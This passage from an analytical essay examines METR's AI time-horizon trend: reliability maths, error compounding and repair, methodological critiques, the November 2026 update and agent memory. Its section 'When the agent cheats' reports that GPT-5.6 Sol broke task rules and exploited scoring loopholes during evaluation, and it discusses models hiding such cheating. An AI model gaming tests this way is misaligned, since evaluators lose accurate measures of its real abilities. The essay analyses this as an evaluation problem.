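| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

None of the trends was clearly slower than exponential. The gap of 40 to 100 times between computer use and software tasks is five to seven doublings. At four months per doubling, agents were about two years behind on computer use. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of this gap. On one computer-use benchmark, its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks.

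If computer use had improved only as fast as self-driving, closing the same gap would take nine to eleven years. The pace in the slowest areas therefore matters a lot for a milestone as broad as AGI, and much less for an Automated Coder. METR's comparison provides little evidence about those areas, because it covers few domains where AI is weak. The benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

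Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern within software. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both.

For some work, human time is the wrong measure. Models' success at answering questions about videos barely depended on the video's length. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

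### The ceiling

To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too hard for the agent. By early 2026, METR was running out of them. No task in its new, expanded test takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the test as nearly saturated.

Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's test can measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so a few successes or failures could change the model's measured time by many hours. METR thought the test could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not precisely enough to compare them numerically or extend the trend. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added Mythos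 Preview to its public chart on 8 May 2026.

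## Why do small gains in reliability lengthen tasks so much?

The time horizon of AI models can double every few months while their scores on short tasks rise by only a point or two, because a long task gives an agent many chances to fail.

Suppose a task is a chain of steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives

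number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate. At 99.9%, it can manage about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the error rate has fallen tenfold, so the horizon has grown tenfold. Whenever errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this relationship to argue that the horizon can keep growing exponentially while the gains in accuracy per step shrink towards zero.

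### A half-life for agents

METR measures tasks in human working time, and nobody knows how many steps an hour contains. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

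chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

The 50% horizon should therefore be about three times as long as the 80% horizon and about 70 times as long as the 99% horizon. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

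The measured gaps are wider. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, and the ratios for the later Opus models were about ten. Part of the excess may be an artefact of errors in the human times, which tend to shorten 80% horizons and lengthen the best models' 50% horizons, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

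Outside METR's tests, the half-life model can fail badly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers graded AI output on tasks from the labour market. By mid-2024, leading systems succeeded 60% of the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The half-life model would put their 80% horizon at about 39 minutes, but the 80% horizon fitted to the data never exceeded about five minutes.

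Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number, k, to the half-life model. If k is 1, the failure rate per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Ord reported in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that k was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon about 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. For the people who did METR's tasks, k was about 0.37, so their success fell off even more slowly on long tasks. The agents' k barely changed over the years, and their horizons grew because their failure rate fell by a similar proportion at every task length.

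The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long. The present data are therefore not enough to determine how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability.

### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

The failure rate may fall during a task because agents get better at the task as they work, but it can also fall across a set of tasks when the rate within each task is constant. For example, if half the tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half, which are easier per minute, had a half-life of eight hours, 29% of all attempts would fail in the first hour. By the ninth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts would be on the easier tasks, and only about 9% of them would fail in that hour.

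Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that whenever METR's curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Most measured ratios of the two horizons are in that range.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The rate seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older data. This apparent rise was weaker on METR's newer test, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

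Even the stronger result assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption by giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second small model showed a larger drop. If the same is true of real projects, an agent that can do each part of a project separately will do worse when it is given all the parts together.

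### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To find the cause of such declines, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and had them answer without reasoning first.

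All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, so its accuracy was falling as it went along.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they added, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they called self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors makes another error more likely. Much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean record, but they still did worse after a faulty one.

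Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models trained to reason were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest that this training rewards models for succeeding at the task rather than for predicting likely text, and that the models worked out each turn from scratch.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the step formula, that is about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude Sonnet 4, a difference too small to show up in a short test. Still, adding numbers from a list is far simpler than an agent's usual work, where the plan can also be wrong.

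Work from 2026 suggests that an agent's error rates on different parts of a task can change separately. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records in a row without reasoning. In 8,000 steps it never lost count of the records, but its errors in recognising records it had already seen rose from about 2 to 11 per 1,000 steps after step 200. When Serval added ten to the count in the model's earlier answer, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each new record, it returned to the right number in all 20, usually within one step.

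Newer models still perform worse over long sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of its scores on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

### What happens when agents repair their mistakes

The step formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. If an agent can repair some of its errors, the horizon depends on how many go unrepaired.

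*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a healthy run has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. The 50% horizon, the number of steps that half of runs survive, rises from about 44 to about 153, although the agent makes mistakes just as often.

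Agents already repair some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), they recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks. The typical recovery took two steps, but some took dozens. If every unrepaired error makes the task fail, repairing a third of all errors lengthens the horizon by about half. Small models recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps.

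Agents seem to have plenty of room to become more reliable. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. Many of these failures look avoidable, although the sample contains only failures and so can't show how often agents recover.

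Software around the model can help too. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised success rates on long tasks by letting agents return to a saved state and try again with what they had learned. Wang and colleagues cite a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it into small parts, checking for errors and voting among several attempts. With 99.9% accuracy per step and no error correction, the chance of completing a million steps is effectively zero. But voting suits tasks with small, clear steps, which much of research doesn't have.

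### Could the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

Error repair is the clearest reason to expect superexponential growth in task length, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, an agent might make an error on 1% of its steps, while the share of those errors it repairs rises by 25 percentage points a year.

| Year | Errors repaired | 50% horizon if the share rises steadily | 50% horizon if unrepaired errors halve each year |
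|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 | 25% | 92 steps | 138 steps |
| 2 | 50% | 138 steps | 277 steps |
| 3 | 75% | 277 steps | 554 steps |
| 4 | 100% | No limit | 1,109 steps |

The second column applies only to the steady rise, where the horizon grows by a third in the first year and by half in the second, doubles in the third, and then has no limit. In the last column, repair also improves every year, but by less each time, and the horizon's growth stays exponential. The argument therefore depends on whether agents keep getting better at repairing the most difficult errors.

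Those errors may be hard for agents to correct. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes a comparison of older models in which the weakest corrected 27% of its own errors and the strongest only 17%. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are the ones it is least able to detect. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models chose between ways to continue a project and were wrong most often when the consequences would appear only much later. Having two GPT-5.6 models reason longer changed their accuracy by about two percentage points at most. An agent can't correct a mistake in time if it has already done months of work based on that mistake before the evidence appears.

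*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* examines two other common arguments. One is that a superintelligent system would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. This assumes that such a system is reachable on the present path. Even if it is, a horizon of a thousand years might be enough. People don't have infinite horizons on METR's tests. In the data Ord used, their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and a little over 20% at 12 hours.

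The other argument is that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks requires more new skill than going from one week to ten weeks. Employers make a similar assumption when they use a week's trial to choose someone for a job that lasts years. But AI systems can already pass many such trials for jobs they can't do, so success on short tasks is weaker evidence of ability on long ones for AI systems than for people. According to the essay, superexponential growth is still plausible, especially inside AI companies, where projects tend to be short.

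The two arguments treat long tasks mainly as difficult, but *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that long tasks also give agents more chances to make a mistake. If difficulty is what limits agents, a sufficiently capable model might suddenly manage tasks of almost any length, but any constant rate of unrecoverable mistakes would keep the horizon finite. One such mistake per 10,000 hours of work would give a 50% horizon of about three and a half working years. That might be enough for an Automated Coder, and the horizon could still grow superexponentially before it reached that length.

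The measurements so far favour ordinary exponential growth. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). But METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says there is a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential, though little data on how strong the effect would be. That uncertainty can move a forecast by more than a decade, and METR's tests don't include tasks long enough to show whether growth speeds up where these arguments predict.

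## How far can the time-horizon trend be trusted?

Some forecasters use METR's latest time-horizon measurement to describe what agents can do now, while others use only the slope of the trend to estimate how long agents will take to reach a longer horizon. Many flaws in the test would make every measurement too high or too low by a similar factor, which would make the description of current agents inaccurate but barely affect the slope. A few flaws could distort the slope or make it irrelevant to work outside the test.

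### Few long tasks and rough human times

METR has too few very long tasks to measure the leading models' time horizons precisely. The table converts METR's 95% intervals into months of progress, assuming that time horizons double every 131 days.

| Model | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Progress the interval spans |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.7 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 9 months |
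| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 17 months |

Including more long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. With the larger test that METR (2026) introduced in January, the upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

These intervals account for chance in which tasks and attempts were sampled, but they treat the human time for each task as exactly known. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For most of its longest tasks, METR uses researchers' estimates of the length, and it estimated that 80% of these fall within a factor of four.

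This noise also creates a bias, because the largest values in a noisy list tend to be exaggerated. METR's longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which would make the best models' estimated horizons too long. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. METR also added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to noiseless data. That suggested a reduction of about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

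Other corrections raise the horizons. METR's average human times leave out people who worked on a task and failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

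The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check one possible bias that could still change it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, it would have underestimated the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

### The choice of curve

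METR fits an S-shaped curve to an agent's results, but several other methods are also reasonable. In March, METR tried about ten alternatives, from curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks to a simple rolling average. These alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed within the published intervals, mainly because those intervals are so wide.

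METR also tested how well the curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate predictions came from curves with the same slope for every model. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information. This particularly affects the 80% horizon, which METR calculates from the slope. METR warned in January that, because each curve has only two numbers to fit, better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

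*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a larger correction in the other direction and puts the true 80% horizons at about a tenth of METR's. According to this analysis, METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but real tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. If the success rate on a typical task is 80%, the rate on an unusually easy task can be at most 20 percentage points higher, while the rate on an unusually hard one can be up to 80 points lower, so the variation pulls the average down.

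So one defensible method doubles an 80% horizon and another divides it by ten. That range is too wide for an employer deciding which jobs to hand over without checking. It matters less for forecasting, because the tenfold correction applies to old and new models alike. The estimated delay to forecasts in the same analysis is no more than about a year. The analysis also found that several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to confirm superexponential growth from the chart.

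### Equal multiples, unequal progress

In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models to test its assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. They scored each model's ability and each task's difficulty, basing difficulty mainly on which models could do the task. They then fitted a flexible curve to see how difficulty rises with human time.

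Over most of the range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes, but between 2 and 30 minutes the curve was almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for the models than one that takes 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's testing procedure may explain part of the flat stretch. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time lengthens the task without making it harder for an AI.

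The leading models passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025. The time horizon doubled a little under eight times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), and about three of those doublings took place below 30 minutes. A growth rate measured from 2023 therefore includes several doublings that were easier than the later ones. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen task families better than a METR-style curve did on all twelve of their scoring measures, but much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so their correction matters less for today's models.

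They also found that repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than they seem to. Models succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of tasks, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running an agent eight times on one task therefore gives METR much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, and extra runs can't make up for the shortage of long tasks.

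Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports it. They plotted the models' ability scores over time without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's points, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's line seems to track general ability on these tasks quite well, even where human time is a poor measure of it.

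A more basic objection is that progress doesn't have to be measured in doublings. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* calls it a bit circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence, and then to discover that competence rises steadily on that scale. The objection also applies to the ability scores, because it is a convention to treat steps as equal when they multiply the odds of success by the same amount. Whether AI improved more between 2023 and 2024 than between 2025 and 2026 may depend on which reasonable scale is used.

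Forecasting from the trend requires the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay roughly the same for longer tasks, which is less certain than the smooth line suggests. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than METR's 30-hour maximum to continue the pattern. Horizons will jump without any change in the pace of AI research if weeks-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult than day-long ones, and will stall if they are much more difficult.

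The same caution applies outside software. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It found time horizons useful for ranking models, but concluded that they depend on the people chosen for comparison and on the kind of task. A time horizon summarises a model's results on one benchmark and shouldn't be read as a property of the model.

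### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran its time-horizon test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. It detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. Cheating includes breaking a task's rules and exploiting loopholes in its scoring. R&D World reported that the model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

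| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is four and a half doublings, or about 20 months at the January pace. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but a company would be unlikely to choose to advertise this result.

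None of the rules is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding them made the interval so wide because it removed data on some of the most informative tasks. For an employer, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, since a faked result is useless. By that measure, Sol was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

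Unlike errors in the human times, cheating could also change the slope of the trend. If each new model cheats more than the last and METR catches it, the usual rule of counting detected cheating as failure will understate growth in the models' abilities. METR will overstate that growth if models get better at hiding their cheating, because it will count some of the cheating as success. The measured trend through 2026 therefore depends partly on how well METR's reviewers detect cheating.

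### Tidy tasks and slow testers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thought it was "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the time-horizon measure and advised people to look for better information.

Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself had listed the main differences from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, single mistakes rarely do much harm, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, which Witkin thought should have been the headline result. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, so the objection is a stronger reason to lower the time-horizon estimates than to expect slower growth.

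Witkin also suspected that models had seen some of the answers in training. Of the 35 task families he identified in the main part of the original test, eleven had public solutions and ten more had public tasks. On the newer test, METR estimates that about 15% of individual tasks are public. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, which is fairly strong evidence that memorised answers don't drive the trend.

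Opus 4.6 was an exception, as its horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few public AI research tasks. It succeeded in 86 to 100% of attempts on four of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at that sort of optimisation problem. Even if METR is right, a handful of tasks changed the leading model's estimated horizon by about three months' worth of progress.

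Witkin was most concerned about the human completion times. METR found most of its testers through its staff's professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per task in the main group. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin reasoned that most people earned more by working slowly. Some testers had little experience with the kind of task they were given. He also noted that the people who maintain METR's code were far faster.

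METR replies in its published explanation that its hours measure how long the tasks take a newcomer, and that it makes the tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents. This addresses the complaint about experience but not the one about hourly pay.

Several readers answered that even badly inflated human completion times would not change the trend's slope. Witkin disagreed, because the inflation may grow with the length of the task. A specialist can't do a ten-second task much faster than a newcomer, but may need only two hours for a task that takes the newcomer sixteen. Correcting for this would narrow the range of task lengths and reduce the slope.

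He's right about the direction, but the effect is limited. Suppose models progressed from 1 minute to 16 hours, about ten doublings, but the 16-hour figure should be 2 hours. Then they made only about seven doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes ten. That difference matters, but growth is still exponential, and the change requires an eightfold error at the top and none at the bottom. For future growth to be slower too, the inflation would have to keep increasing with task length.

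One reader pointed to METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, which found broadly similar trends in other kinds of work. In a reply published by Transformer, Witkin argued that those benchmarks share the same faults. Many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, the tasks are also tidy, and AI companies train models to do well on them. The agreement between the trends is therefore weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

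Data from real workplaces would help more, and AI companies have begun to publish some. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use by their own staff. He estimated that the best model's 80% horizon on METR's scale would be 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central estimates for the companies' internal work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, or 133 and 177 times shorter. When he compared the same models, the gaps were smaller, at 33 and 41 times.

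Those ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. Staff also ask for things that are impossible or badly described, while METR includes only tasks with a workable solution. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Naam acknowledged and replied to objections about both the index and impossible tasks.

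Still, a constant 33-fold gap would put time horizons on real work about five doublings, or nearly two years, behind the benchmark. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate. If the slower growth continues, it will be a more serious problem for the trend than anything in Witkin's article, because neither the benchmark's time horizons nor their growth rate would then apply to ordinary work.

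### The opposite charge

Some critics think METR's figures make AI look weaker than it is. People fail many of METR's longer tasks too, so a 50% success rate can be a higher standard than people meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend suggested that agents would match people on tasks of every length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

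The faster growth comes partly from how the new measure is defined. It is the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses people's. The agent's curve starts higher on short tasks but falls faster as tasks get longer. In a hypothetical example, people succeed half the time on 90-minute tasks, and the agent's curve is twice as steep as theirs.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Length at which agent and people are equally reliable |
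|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| 2 hours | 2 hours 40 minutes |

Each doubling of the agent's horizon quadruples the crossing point. If the curves were closer to parallel, the crossing point would grow even faster, and small errors in either slope would change it a lot. The comparison also assumes that METR's testers failed because the work was hard for people, but some were working outside their specialism. The crossing point is a reasonable measure of whether an agent can replace a contractor on such tasks, but a shaky basis for predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

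Evidence from large projects is a better reason to think the horizons are too short. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra noted that METR's dataset had 19 software engineering tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes, and four reliably. Agents had also built web browsers and a C compiler, and ported a huge game, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a simple reading of the horizons would suggest. After February's results, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

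These projects had very detailed specifications and existing programs to compare the results with, which fits Greenblatt's observation that agents do best when they can test their own work. Naam's figures come from messier work, so both findings can be true. An agent may be able to complete a month-long project with a detailed specification and still fail at many half-hour office jobs.

### METR's November update

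On 20 November 2026, METR extended its test to address some of these problems. Kinniment and colleagues limited the update to public models and to abilities relevant to AI research. They added tasks estimated to be far longer than those in the earlier test, along with more open-ended ones.

The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and it had comfortably exceeded Cotra's prediction for the end of the year.

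The reported doubling time is slightly shorter than the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR measured in January, but one new reading can't establish such a small difference. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours by November at the new pace, and to 29 hours if horizons doubled every seven months. The new reading of about 40 hours could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so it is compatible with both. Evidence for faster growth has to come from many models over several years. The human times for the new long tasks are also estimates, so the test's oldest weakness remains at the longer task lengths that models now reach.

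The results were different on the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a routine part of METR's work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

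Models that can complete a week of software work but can't produce one useful test design have uneven abilities. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning, as Todd described, works best when someone can check the result quickly. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short on them.

The judgement results have limits too. "Useful" is a threshold, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the best design was nearly good enough or hopeless. An organisation that specialises in designing evaluations may also have higher standards than most. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so people have to set the standard as well as compete with the models. Neither task directly tests running AI experiments, where a model can at least try an idea and see what happens. Claude Opus 5's preliminary results on research taste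 also suggest that the gap is smaller where answers can be checked.

The gap's effect on forecasts still depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder mostly does the kind of work on which METR's trend has continued, but a Superhuman AI Researcher must also decide which experiments are worth doing and whether a surprising result means anything. A forecaster who uses the same trend line for both assumes that judgement will improve along with coding, and the November results are a reason to doubt that.

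### Level errors cost months, rate errors cost years

For software tasks with a clear goal, every reanalysis so far has found the same direction and roughly the same pace, but the exact horizon estimates have changed. How much this matters for a forecast depends on how far away the milestone is. The table starts from METR's estimate of about 40 hours in November 2026 and changes one assumption at a time.

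| Assumption | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| True horizon is only 20 hours | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| True horizon is only 4 hours | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 40 hours now, doubling every 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

Even if the current time horizon is overstated tenfold, each date is delayed by only a year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the one-month horizon arrives about seven months later and the one-year horizon more than a year and a half later. Whether METR's tasks are too easy or its testers too slow therefore matters for a short forecast. For a longer one, it matters more whether growth on messy work keeps pace with growth on METR's tests, and Naam's four months of company data are an early sign that it may not.

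The trend is least reliable for choosing between models released a few months apart. Cheating alone could raise GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon from level with Opus 4.6's to far above that of every public model of its time. The trend is also a poor guide to what agents can do unsupervised, because the 80% horizon changes so much with the method used to measure it. If METR ever manages to measure a horizon of a working year, that would show that an agent can finish a year-long software task with a clear goal and a checkable result, but not that it could choose a worthwhile project for the year, an ability METR has only begun to test.

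## Does the lack of lasting memory hold the date back?

METR measures the length of a task by how many hours it takes a capable newcomer, but people get faster as they learn the work. The staff who maintained METR's own code worked on it far faster than outside contractors, presumably in large part because they already knew it. An agent that starts every job as a newcomer never gains that advantage, however long its time horizon. Whether this delays transformative AI depends on how far other kinds of memory can make up for the lack of lasting memory, and on whether the milestone requires human-like learning.

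### Five ways for an agent to remember

Suppose an AI assistant drafts two letters a week for an investment adviser, who corrects every draft for six months. She states some preferences outright, such as never using clients' first names. Others show only in her edits. For example, she cuts the jokes when a client has lost money. In the fourth month she changes her mind and wants the figures at the top instead of the end. Each session, including the client's papers, comes to about 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or 15,000 words.

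The simplest memory is the context window. As long as the earlier sessions are in the window, the assistant has every edit word for word, and it may pick up the pattern with the jokes although nobody has described it. This is in-context learning, in which a model's behaviour changes with the text in its window while its weights stay the same. The 52 sessions add up to just over a million tokens. In 2025, Claude and Gemini had windows of a million tokens or more, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. GPT-5's window of 400,000 would have been full after ten weeks. Rereading also takes a lot of processing. If the assistant reads the whole record once per session, it processes about 28 million tokens over the six months, about 26 times as many as if it started afresh each time.

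When the window fills up, the scaffold can have the model replace the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. This takes one extra request and makes later sessions cheaper, but the summary tends to keep conclusions and lose the reasons and exceptions. Twenty sessions might shrink to a page that correctly records the adviser's preference for a restrained tone but not when a joke is welcome. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements they had worked out together because the summary left out the reasons for them.

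With notes in a file, the model decides what to save, and the wording stays the same until someone edits it. The rule about first names is therefore safe, but the pattern with the jokes is saved only if the model detects it and writes it down. Notes take little storage and compute, but they go out of date. If the assistant adds "figures at the top" in month four without deleting "figures at the end", it has two contradictory instructions.

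A retrieval system keeps all 52 sessions in full outside the context window. Before each new letter, it searches for the passages that most resemble the current job and adds perhaps ten of them to the context. Indexing and searching the sessions takes far less computation than rereading everything, but the assistant can't use what the search misses. For example, a search for letters about losses will find some from which the adviser cut the jokes, but the assistant can only see the pattern by comparing them with letters about gains, where she left the jokes in.

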